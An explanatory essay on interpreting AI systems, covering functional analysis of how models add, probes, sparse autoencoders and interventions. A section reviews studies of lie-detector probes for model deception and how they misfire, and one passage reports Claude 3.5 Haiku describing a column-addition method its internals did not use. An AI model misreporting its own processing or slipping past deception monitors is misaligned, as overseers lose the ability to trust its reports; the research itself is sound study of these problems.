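A model's score on sums like 36 + 59 is a poor guide to how it will handle longer numbers or what mistakes it will make, because there are several methods of addition and they fail in different cases. Researchers use functional analysis to try to work out which method a system uses, by explaining its capacity to add in terms of simpler sub-capacities and how they are organised.

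Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, illustrated the idea with an assembly line. The line can make its product because its workers and machines can each do a simpler task, and they do these tasks in a certain order. A component's function is whichever of its capacities helps explain what the whole system can do. In an analysis of how the circulatory system transports food and oxygen, the heart's function is to pump. The heart also makes a noise, but the noise doesn't help explain transport.

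Almost any capacity can be split up in some trivial way. Cummins therefore held that an analysis explains more when the sub-capacities are much simpler than the original capacity and different in kind from it, so that more of the explanation comes from how they are organised. Saying that a model can add because it can add 36 and 59, 36 and 60, and so on explains little, because each sub-capacity is still addition, is not much simpler than the original, and is barely organised with the others.

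The neuroscientist David Marr drew a related distinction in his book *Vision* (1982) between three levels of description: what a system computes and why (computational), how it represents the inputs and what steps it takes (algorithmic), and what physically carries out the steps (implementational). Two adding machines can compute the same sums with different algorithms, and the same algorithm can run on gears or transistors. A test score is mostly evidence about the computational level, while functional analysis aims to describe the algorithmic one. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, apply the distinction to comparisons between models and people, pointing out that a model may solve the same task as a person while using different representations and algorithms.

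### Three ways to add 36 and 59

Column addition, the method schools teach, has three sub-capacities: lining up the digits, recalling one-digit sums and carrying. To add 36 and 59, the adder works out 6 + 9 = 15, writes 5, carries 1, and then works out 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, which gives 95. If it leaves out the carry, it gets 85.

A second method runs two processes in parallel and doesn't carry digits. One process estimates the size of the answer, say "about 92", while the other works out that the answer ends in 5. The method then picks 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate can be quite inaccurate, since anything between 90 and 100 leads to the right answer, but an estimate of 88 would produce 85.

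The third method relies on memory. In the extreme case, a system stores the answers to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It could instead store many partial rules, such as "two odd numbers have an even sum" or "a number in the thirties plus one in the fifties is between 80 and 98", and choose the answer that the most rules support.

All three methods can produce 95, and the first two can easily produce 85, so one answer doesn't separate them. An evaluator who sees only answers would need comparisons like these:

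| Comparison | Column addition | Rough size and last digit | Stored answers and rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 against 41 + 54 (same total, but only the first needs a carry) | More errors on 36 + 59 | About equal | Depends on which sums are familiar |
| Answers wrong by exactly ten | Too low if the sum needs a carry, too high if it doesn't | Too low and too high about equally often | No fixed direction |
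| 36 + 59 against 59 + 36 | About equal | About equal | May differ |
| Two six-digit numbers | Works, with more chances to slip | Fails unless the estimate is far more precise | Fails outside the familiar range |

The last row follows from the arithmetic. If the second process supplies only the last digit, the size estimate must be within 5 of the true sum, however large the sum is. For a sum near 900,000, that means an error of less than one part in 180,000.

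The methods would also produce different dissociations, cases where one ability fails and another survives. A column adder that lost the ability to carry would still get 41 + 54 right. A system with parallel processes for the approximate size and the last digit could lose the last-digit process and still answer in the nineties, or lose the size process and still give an answer ending in 5. If a system relies on many overlapping rules, losing one should make it somewhat less accurate on the sums that rule covers and have very little effect on others.

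These predictions depend on extra assumptions. For example, the second row assumes that the size estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. If the estimate were worse for sums that need a carry, the parallel method could look much like column addition.

### What errors in long sums reveal

Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) collected evidence of this kind on longer numbers in *AI-rithmetic*. They tested models from 2025 or earlier on 100 random sums at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code became less accurate as the numbers got longer. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 92.4% of the errors made by Gemini 2.5 Pro without code, 87.9% of those made by Claude Opus 4.1 and 62.9% of those made by GPT-5.

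One kind was the "close carry" error, where a model carries when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. The models went wrong far more often in these borderline cases than in others. A schoolchild who forgets to carry should forget about as often after 6 + 9 = 15 as after 4 + 6 = 10. The difference suggests the models were comparing some approximate quantity with a threshold, which is closer to estimating a carry than to looking it up.

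*The Shape of Addition* (2026) gives a mathematical model of such errors. Suppose that the carry is the whole-number part of a quantity $\Phi$, and that the system has access only to $\Phi$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The noise makes the carry too low with probability

$$P(\text{too low}) = Q\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\delta$ is the fractional part of $\Phi$ and $Q(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z$. With $\sigma = 0.05$, a carry with $\Phi = 1.05$ comes out too low about 16% of the time, and one with $\Phi = 1.5$ almost never does. The fitted noise rose from 0.05 for sums of three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, the error rate for $\Phi = 1.05$ would be about 42%.

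Bie and colleagues also found that close carry errors looked largely independent. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability $p$, it gets all $n$ of them right with probability $(1-p)^n$. About 19% of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so a 50-digit sum has nine or ten. If $p$ is 2%, a model gets them all right about 82% of the time. An evaluator can therefore estimate $p$ on short sums and predict accuracy on long ones.

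The other common mistake was misalignment, in which a model adds the right digits in the wrong columns. This seems to come from tokenization. GPT-5's tokenizer cuts numbers into groups of three digits, and GPT-5 did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Claude Opus 4.1 most often misaligned numbers by three digits, while the Gemini models usually misaligned them by one.

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors were close carries, whereas most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. When one patient loses only the first of two abilities and another loses only the second, psychologists take this as evidence that the abilities are separate. The evidence here is weaker because both abilities were impaired in all three models. Still, the models' answers alone give a reason to treat aligning and carrying as distinct sub-capacities.

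### Does an analysis explain anything without the parts?

Piccinini and Craver (2011), in *Integrating psychology and neuroscience*, argued that functional analyses are sketches of mechanisms, meaning incomplete mechanistic explanations that become full ones when researchers fill in the missing structure. For example, column addition requires something to hold the carried 1 until the next column. A functional analysis doesn't identify what holds it, but the analysis is true of a system only if some part or state does. They concluded that psychology and neuroscience describe the same mechanisms, so psychological explanation is not independent of neuroscience.

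Others defend the independence of functional analysis. *Explanatory Autonomy of Cognitive Models* argues that psychological and neuroscientific models may not fit together neatly, because they use different basic concepts, account for different experiments and face different tests. Cummins's paper also suggests that when a system's organisation explains most of a capacity, the physical details matter less, so a person and a machine may be able to solve a problem for substantially the same reason. If a child and a mechanical calculator both add in columns, functional analysis explains what they have in common, which a list of either one's parts would not.

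The sketch view also faces a dilemma. If any organised set of sub-capacities counts as a mechanism, nobody disagrees with the view. But if an analysis is acceptable only once someone has found the parts, the view rules out much of the psychology that rests on behavioural experiments. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, takes a middle position. She agrees that leaving out structure doesn't make functional analysis a different kind of explanation, but argues that functional analysis also involves the structure of a task. If tasks exist independently of the mechanisms that perform them, functional analysis is a distinct kind of explanation. For example, carrying plausibly belongs to the task of adding in decimal notation, whatever does the adding.

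For AI systems, whether an analysis is true of the system matters more than whether it is complete, and both sides accept that it can be false. Researchers usually check an analysis by matching sub-capacities to components, which Kästner and Crook call localisation in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a label reading "phone" stuck on it. Ordinary reliability tests hadn't predicted this, but it was easy to explain once researchers had found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and written words.

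### What researchers found inside

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. They trained a second network to approximate parts of the model using features, which are units that respond to something a person can often recognise. They then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others as the model produced its answer.

The graph looked much like the parallel method. On one path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 led to a feature for "the sum is near 92". On another, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" led to one for "ends in 5". The two paths together favoured 95. The method relied partly on memory, because the model had in effect stored the table of one-digit sums.

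The researchers tested the graph by suppressing features. When they suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 and kept the size estimate. The parallel method predicts this kind of change, in which the last digit changes but the size estimate doesn't. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, but the model answered 91. The account is therefore right that the paths are separate, but it doesn't predict every digit.

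They also found that the "6 plus 9" feature was active outside arithmetic questions, when the model was predicting the year of an academic citation. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 had to date from 1995. When they replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998. A table of stored answers to written sums would not generalise to citations.

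When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described column addition, in which it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. The graph contained no such procedure. The model had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had separately learned to add. In this case, its explanation was therefore not evidence that it used column addition (a later section discusses whether models can ever report on their own processing).

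Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a conclusion closer to the third method. They studied four open models and looked for the neurons that mattered most for arithmetic. In the middle and late layers of Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough. They matched 91% of these neurons to a simple rule, such as responding when the result is between 150 and 180. Switching off all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy on the sums it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other sums by less. They called the mechanism a "bag of heuristics", neither a robust algorithm nor pure memorisation.

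Nikankin and colleagues found that the sums the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, but the neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer. Having too few rules for a sum therefore does not explain the errors. They also acknowledge that they chose the categories of rule themselves, and that models which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

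Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined how models represent the numbers in the first place. They found that three models represent a number $a$ approximately by combining $a$ itself with

$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

For each $T$, the number has a position on a circle, like the hand of a clock. Numbers with the same last digit share a position on the circle with $T = 10$. To add 36 and 59 on this circle, a system can turn the hand 0.6 of the way round and then another 0.9, which leaves it halfway round, at the position for 5. On the circle with $T = 100$, the turns are 0.36 and 0.59, which add up to 0.95, the position for 95.

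To check that the models use this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced activations with the values their formula predicted. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activations and 3.09 for a polynomial formula of the same size. A version fitted to numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect. They found that GPT-J's middle layers build the representation of the sum and its later layers turn that into an answer. But they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers, so it remains a hypothesis that the models use trigonometric identities to do it.

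Both studies examine GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and one describes a bag of heuristics while the other describes an algorithm. The findings are more compatible than these labels. A neuron that responds to every sum ending in 5 follows a simple rule, and it could do so by reading a position on the circle with $T = 10$. The remaining dispute is whether the rules are a loose collection or the working parts of one procedure. The two descriptions therefore differ on Cummins's third criterion, the complexity of the organisation, which he thought was a matter of degree.

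*Close enough?* (2026) reports a later finding by Baeumel and colleagues that models have separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when they read a three-digit number as one token. This separation is one element of column addition. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes work by Feucht and colleagues, who found that Llama-3.1-8B reuses a single base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours, rather than the separate circle of twelve one might have expected for months. Because the mechanism is shared, a model that is bad at certain sums should also be bad at the matching questions about months, which behavioural tests could check.

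Functional analysis can rule out some of the methods a model might be using before anyone looks inside it. A model that is equally accurate with and without carries, and whose wrong answers are sometimes ten too high and sometimes ten too low, is probably not adding in columns. Functional analysis can also find the weakest sub-capacity and predict where new failures will occur, as the work on close carries did. It needs errors to do this, though. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% of the 10,000 two-digit sums right, which leaves 200 mistakes to study. If a model makes none, an evaluator can test it on longer numbers, but the model may not use the same method for those. Behaviour could hardly have shown that a mechanism for adding decimal numbers also handles months, because a separate mechanism could give the same answers.

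### Evidence about downstream effects

Gupta and colleagues call evidence of downstream effects "functional". Such evidence has to show that a behaviour consistently produces an effect in a context that could plausibly arise in deployment, and it does not involve sub-capacities.

Requiring a plausible context excludes effects that appear only in a contrived scenario. The effect must also be consistent, which means it survives reasonable changes in prompts, wording, users and settings. If the effect is on people, the study normally has to measure people. When a language model rates a reply as misleading, its rating is at best a prediction that the reply would mislead a person.

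Gupta and colleagues point to research on how conversations with language models change opinions. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory, explained why they believed it and rated their confidence in it, then had a three-round conversation with GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers instructed the model to argue against the theory with some participants and to discuss an unrelated topic with a control group. The conversations about the theory reduced belief in it by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

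The study meets the requirements fairly well. People do discuss their beliefs with chatbots, the effect held across many theories, and the participants themselves reported the change. The control group shows that chatting with a model did not by itself cause the change. But the study used one model that was instructed to persuade, so it doesn't show how often models change people's minds without being asked to. The effect was also a welcome one, so researchers would have to run the same design with different instructions to find out whether a model can spread false beliefs equally well.

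A study like this can be good evidence that a model influences people while providing no evidence about how it produces its arguments. Participants' ratings would be the same whether the model retrieved familiar rebuttals or worked out new ones. The effect also doesn't require an intention to persuade, since a leaflet can change someone's mind too. Gupta and colleagues draw on this point when they suggest that deception might be defined as systematically producing outputs that make an evaluator less accurate. Under that definition, researchers can measure deception without first settling whether the model intends anything.

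Functional analysis gets closer than test results to how a system works internally, but on its own it yields only a hypothesis about the system's organisation. Haiku's additions show that a natural hypothesis can be wrong even when the answers are right. Neither test results nor functional analysis settles whether a system has experiences. Analysing how a pocket calculator adds, for example, leaves open whether there is anything it is like to be a calculator. Philosophers known as functionalists hold that the right functional organisation is enough for a mind. Even they would need to say which organisation that is, and being able to add or persuade doesn't show that a system has it.

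## What follows when information can be read from a model's activations?

If a model adds in columns, something inside it has to store the carried 1 until it adds the next column. Researchers can look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from the model's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of AI systems, describes many such studies between 2016 and 2019. They tested whether activations contained information about syntactic categories, sentence length and many other properties, and very often they did. Finding information with a probe is easier than working out what the result implies about the model.

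### How a linear probe works

To look for the carry, a researcher gives the model a few thousand sums and records its activations at one layer, at the last token of each sum. Each recording is a list of numbers $h$, perhaps 4,096 of them. The researcher labels a sum 1 if its units column needs a carry and 0 if it doesn't, so 36 + 59 gets a 1 and 41 + 54 gets a 0. A linear probe then estimates the probability of a carry as

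$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where $w$ contains one weight for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a constant. A fitting procedure adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities match the labels as closely as possible, while the model itself stays unchanged. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the probe predicts a carry when an activation lies far enough along it. (For a property with more than two values, softmax takes the place of this function.)

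The last step is to test the probe on sums that were not used to fit it. With 4,096 weights and a constant, a linear probe can fit nearly any labelling of 4,097 activations perfectly, including a random one, so its accuracy on the fitted sums means little. The researcher also needs a baseline, because if 90% of the sums need no carry, a probe that always predicts "no carry" will be right 90% of the time.

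### When the probe does the work itself

Even high accuracy on new sums doesn't show that the model has worked out the carry. Suppose the activations contain only the last digits of the two numbers. For 36 + 59, a probe with weights of 1 and 1 and a constant of −9.5 computes 6 + 9 − 9.5 = 5.5, which gives a 0.996 probability of a carry. For 41 + 54, it computes −4.5, which gives 0.011. The probe will be right about every sum because it adds the digits itself.

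A probe can also memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech. Most words in the test data also occur in the training data, so a probe that can identify the word can often supply the tag from memory. To measure this, they created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45. "Dog" might always count as a verb, for example. The model knows nothing about these random tags, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

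$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The larger probe's 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo, even though it is slightly higher, because that probe could learn arbitrary tags almost as well. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy on the real tags by 0.1 points.

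Considering selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's slightly higher accuracy may only mean that words are easier to identify there.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks don't resemble natural language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb but a control task gives it the same tag in every sentence. The ideal solution to a control task is therefore pure memorisation. This means selectivity measures how far a probe could rely on memory, and it can miss other shortcuts, as with the probe that adds digits. If the researcher gave each of the 100 pairs of last digits a random label, a probe with only the two digits to work with could not learn them all. Its selectivity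 would be high, even though it computes the carry itself.

It seems better to design the control around the most plausible shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an internal state from a model's chain of thought would produce the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the chain do so more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising how early a state is. One of the controls therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The study measured probe performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is chance). All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B, so position can't be the whole explanation.

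### Carrying information, making it usable and using it

When a probe can read a property from a model's activations, researchers often say that the model "represents" that property. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, distinguishes three things this can mean.

In the weakest sense, an internal state represents something if it carries information about it, meaning that the two are statistically dependent. In this sense, a person's heart rate represents how excited they are, and every layer of a network represents its input. A more demanding sense requires the information to be usable, which can mean that it is relevant to the system's goals, in a format that some later process could read, or both. The retina's output contains information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process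 it heavily before that information is easy to extract. The most demanding sense requires the system to use the state, so that the state affects later processing or behaviour.

A linear probe mainly tests whether information is in a format that a linear function can read. Researchers reasonably assume that if a linear probe can read the information, a later layer could too. A very powerful probe tests for little more than whether the information is present. That test is easy to pass, because processing can't add information about the input, so whatever a probe could read from a late layer was already in the text in some form. If a linear probe succeeds at layer 20 and fails at layer 5, the layers in between have probably put the information into a more accessible format. When a linear probe fails, the information may still be present in another format.

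The information a state carries also isn't enough to establish what it represents, because a state that correlates with one property usually correlates with several. Baker and colleagues give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and the texture of a surface.

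### Information that the model does not use

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether a model uses what probes can read. They studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe to read a property from BERT's last layer, then deleted the direction that the probe had found. For a single direction $w$ of length 1, the deletion is

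$$h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$$

They trained another probe on what was left, deleted its direction too, and repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than guessing the most common label. Then they had BERT predict words from the altered activations. Since deleting any direction can harm BERT's predictions, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. Without any deletion, BERT's accuracy was about 94%.

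| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions deleted | Word prediction afterwards | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.12% | 59.25% | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% |
| Named entities | 93.53% | 86.09% | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.34% | 31.76% | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.00% | 11.44% | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% |

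The probe could read where phrases start, but deleting that information did not hurt BERT's predictions. Deleting the part of speech lowered accuracy by about 32 points, far more than random deletion did, so BERT seems to use it. The last row is much less informative than it looks, because deleting almost any 738 of the 768 dimensions of BERT's activations at this layer would ruin its predictions. Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much deleting it affected BERT's predictions.

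In these tests, BERT's input included the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the word, deleting information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.71% to 56.89%, while random deletion lowered it to 57.46%, so BERT may use this information slightly in that case. It may also use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the last one. But the experiment shows that information can be easy to read at a layer and make almost no difference to what the model computes from there. Showing this required deleting the information, which a probe alone does not do.

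### What deception probes detect

Probes would be very useful as lie detectors. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained two on Llama 3.3 70B. The first used factual statements paired with instructions to be honest or dishonest, and the second used role-plays in which the model's character had a reason either to lie or to tell the truth. Deceptive examples in data like this may share many other features, such as dramatic situations or false sentences, and a probe can use any of them.

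Gupta and colleagues tested both probes on replies that resembled deception but deceived nobody, so the correct label was always "honest". In the sarcasm test, the model described the Mona Lisa as a "completely-underappreciated" masterpiece. In the recital test, it played an actor in rehearsal and repeated a scripted excuse about a grandmother's surgery. In the translation test, it put an employee's fake excuse for missing work into Spanish.

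The probes wrongly flagged 87% to 100% of replies as deceptive in the tests of sarcasm and recital, a game of "wrong answers only" and a set of counterfactuals. Their false positive rates were below 36% for translation, paraphrase and playing an alien new to Earth. In the test with a medieval peasant who states false beliefs, the probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of replies and the other probe flagged 4%.

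Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes may be detecting role-play, false statements or text related to deception. None of these alone explains all the results. The translated excuse is as closely related to deception as the recited one, but the probes flagged it much less often. Falsehood could explain why the probes mostly didn't flag the alien, who correctly names Russia as the largest country in the published example, but one probe also didn't flag the peasant. Each probe has probably learned its own mixture of cues. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had acknowledged that their probes can detect deception-related topics instead of deception. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but also miss more real deception. The tests cover only these two probes on one model, and Gupta and colleagues don't claim that all probes fail this way.

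*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) looked for the cues directly by having three models play 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. On Llama 3.3 70B, most earlier probes could tell the characters' false answers from the default assistant's true ones, with an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. But only the false answers followed a prompt that set up a character, so a probe could separate them by detecting the prompt alone. When the researchers put both kinds of answer after the same character prompt, the AUROC of the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438, which is below chance. The AUROC of the probe trained on role-play fell from 0.941 to 0.819.

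Another of their tests separated truthfulness from instruction-following. The prompt asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the answer was either "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, or "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. All but one of the earlier probes tended to rate the wrong answers that followed the instruction as more truthful, and the exception had inverted scores in several other tests. Models learn in training both to follow instructions and to tell the truth, so a probe for one can easily track the other instead.

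Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts, adding examples in which the prompt ordered the model to answer wrongly, so the obedient answer was false. The new probe scored 0.980 on the original character test and 0.976 when both answers followed the same prompt. It also scored 1.000 on the obedience test and two similar cue tests, but the researchers had built its training data with those cues in mind. The character results are better evidence because the training data contained no characters. The researchers expect that more misleading cues remain. On Gemma 4 31B, one earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all three cue tests but 0.171 on the characters.

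This is an improvement, but it doesn't answer the objection of Gupta and colleagues, because the new probe has a different target. Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says as a default assistant, even when the model is playing a role. A probe that works perfectly by this standard should flag false statements made in character, which Gupta and colleagues would count as false positives. The broader target may well be the right one for protecting users from false information, but detecting it doesn't show whether a model intends to deceive.

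### Features found without labels

A probe can find only properties that somebody has thought to label. Researchers also look for structure in activations with sparse autoencoders, which don't need labels. These are meant to get around the problem that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network stores more features than it has neurons, giving each feature its own direction in activation space and activating only a few at a time.

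A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. It converts an activation $x$ into a much longer list $f$, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that removes negative values. In the standard version, training minimises

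$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, the second penalises using many features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Each entry of $f$ is a feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is its direction. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 features for Gemma-2-2B. In some of these dictionaries, about 160 features were active at a time.

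There are too many features to label by hand, so one language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description, such as "math expressions". Another model uses the description to predict which of a set of new passages activate the feature, and its accuracy is the interpretability score. A description can score well and still be too broad. If a feature responds only to drug names, the label "medical text" will score well on randomly chosen passages, because few of them are medical.

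A high score also doesn't show that the model learned the feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers and trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activations. In the larger models, features from the randomised networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones. The scores fell to nearly chance only when the researchers replaced each input token with fresh noise.

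A randomised network can't predict text, but it still responds consistently to the same token. An autoencoder can therefore find a feature for a particular word, and such a feature is easy to describe. Heap and colleagues found that features from randomised networks tended to respond to one token or a few. Features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers only in the trained networks. The trained networks seem to contain more abstract features, but the interpretability score doesn't measure abstractness.

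As a baseline, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model but restricted the autoencoder, starting each feature at a random direction and preventing it from moving far. These features scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for normal ones, and did about as well at classifying text (0.69 against 0.72) and at editing facts in the model's output (0.73 against 0.72). However, the limit allowed each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning. When the researchers froze the directions, the autoencoders rebuilt activations much less accurately and scored only 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, though they could still match normal ones at classifying text.

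Korznikov and colleagues' test on artificial data is harder to dismiss, because they generated the activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations. Three of the four recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all common ones, and the best recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations well while missing most of the features that make them up. They present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

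The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, moved features from larger dictionaries for GPT-2 into smaller ones. Some features only duplicated what the smaller dictionary already had, but others helped it reconstruct the activations more accurately, so they must have captured something it had missed. The lack of a feature for some concept is therefore weak evidence that the model has no information about that concept.

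A larger dictionary can merge concepts that a smaller one keeps separate, so it isn't simply more complete. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features needs two of them to describe a blue square, but one with nine can have a single feature for each combination, and the penalty on active features favours using one feature over two. Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. A feature for Einstein broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. So finding an Einstein feature doesn't show that the model represents Einstein as a basic unit. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

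### The claim that the evidence supports

In another paper titled *Position*, on causal claims about language models, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) state what a successful probe establishes, using refusal as their example. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations $h$ whether the model will refuse a request ($y$), then

$$p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$$

Successfully predicting refusal from a layer's activations supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer might encode something else that affects both these activations and the refusal. Some researchers also reject the claim that the model "represents" refusal there. Baker and colleagues would allow that word in its weaker senses, so a report should state which sense it means.

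The full claim about the carry would be that a linear probe can read it from a given layer, on a given kind of sum, with a stated accuracy, and that the probe is more accurate than the controls and than always guessing the most common label, by a stated margin. The full claim about a labelled feature would be that its description predicts with a stated accuracy when the feature is active on a given kind of text.

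## What do interventions on a model's internals establish?

Suppose a model answers "What time is it 3 hours after 2:00?" with "5:00", and a probe on one attention head can distinguish questions that say "after" from questions that say "before". The model may still rely on other components to select addition rather than subtraction. To find out whether the head affects the answer, a researcher has to change the head's output and see whether the answer changes.

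Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, connect such interventions to the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation. On that theory, X is a direct cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability while everything else in the system stays fixed. Biologists reason the same way when they disable a gene to learn what it contributes. Researchers who study a model have an advantage over biologists because they can rerun the model on exactly the same question as often as they like.

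### Ablation, patching and steering

In an ablation, the researcher first runs the model on a set of questions and records the probability it gives each right answer. They then run it again while overwriting the output of one attention head, and measure how far those probabilities fall. The simplest replacement value is zero, but if the head's output is usually around 5 and later layers have adapted to that, 0 is as unusual an input for them as 10. Mean ablation instead uses the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, which removes only what varies across the set. If every reference prompt asks for addition, the average still carries the information that the task is addition, so the ablation can't test whether the head supplies it.

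Ablation can show that a head matters without showing what it contributes. Activation patching is more specific, because the replacement activation comes from a prompt that differs in one chosen respect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three runs. In the clean run, the model gets "What time is it 3 hours after 2:00?" and the researcher saves the head's activation. In the corrupted run, the model gets "What time is it 3 hours before 2:00?" and should answer "11:00". In the patched run, the model gets the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher overwrites the head's activation with the saved one.

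A common measure of the effect is the logit difference (LD), which here is the model's score for "5:00" minus its score for "11:00", before softmax turns scores into probabilities. Researchers usually normalise it:

$$\text{patching score} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Take some made-up numbers. In the clean run the logit difference is 4, so at a temperature of 1 the model gives "5:00" about 55 times the probability of "11:00". In the corrupted run it is −2, so "11:00" is about seven times as probable. In the patched run it is 2.5. The score is then

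$$\frac{2.5 - (-2)}{4 - (-2)} = \frac{4.5}{6} = 0.75$$

Patching this one head recovered three quarters of the difference between the two runs. The scores of different heads need not add up to 1, so this result doesn't show that the head contributes three quarters of the total effect.

Steering adds something to an activation instead of replacing it. The researcher might average a layer's activations over many "after" questions and subtract the average over many "before" questions, which gives a direction $v$. While the model processes a new "before" question, they change the activation $h$ to

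$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

and check whether the answers move towards addition as $\alpha$ grows. A large $\alpha$ can push the activation to values that no ordinary prompt produces, and almost any large push will change the output somehow. A random direction of the same length is therefore a useful comparison.

### Necessity and sufficiency

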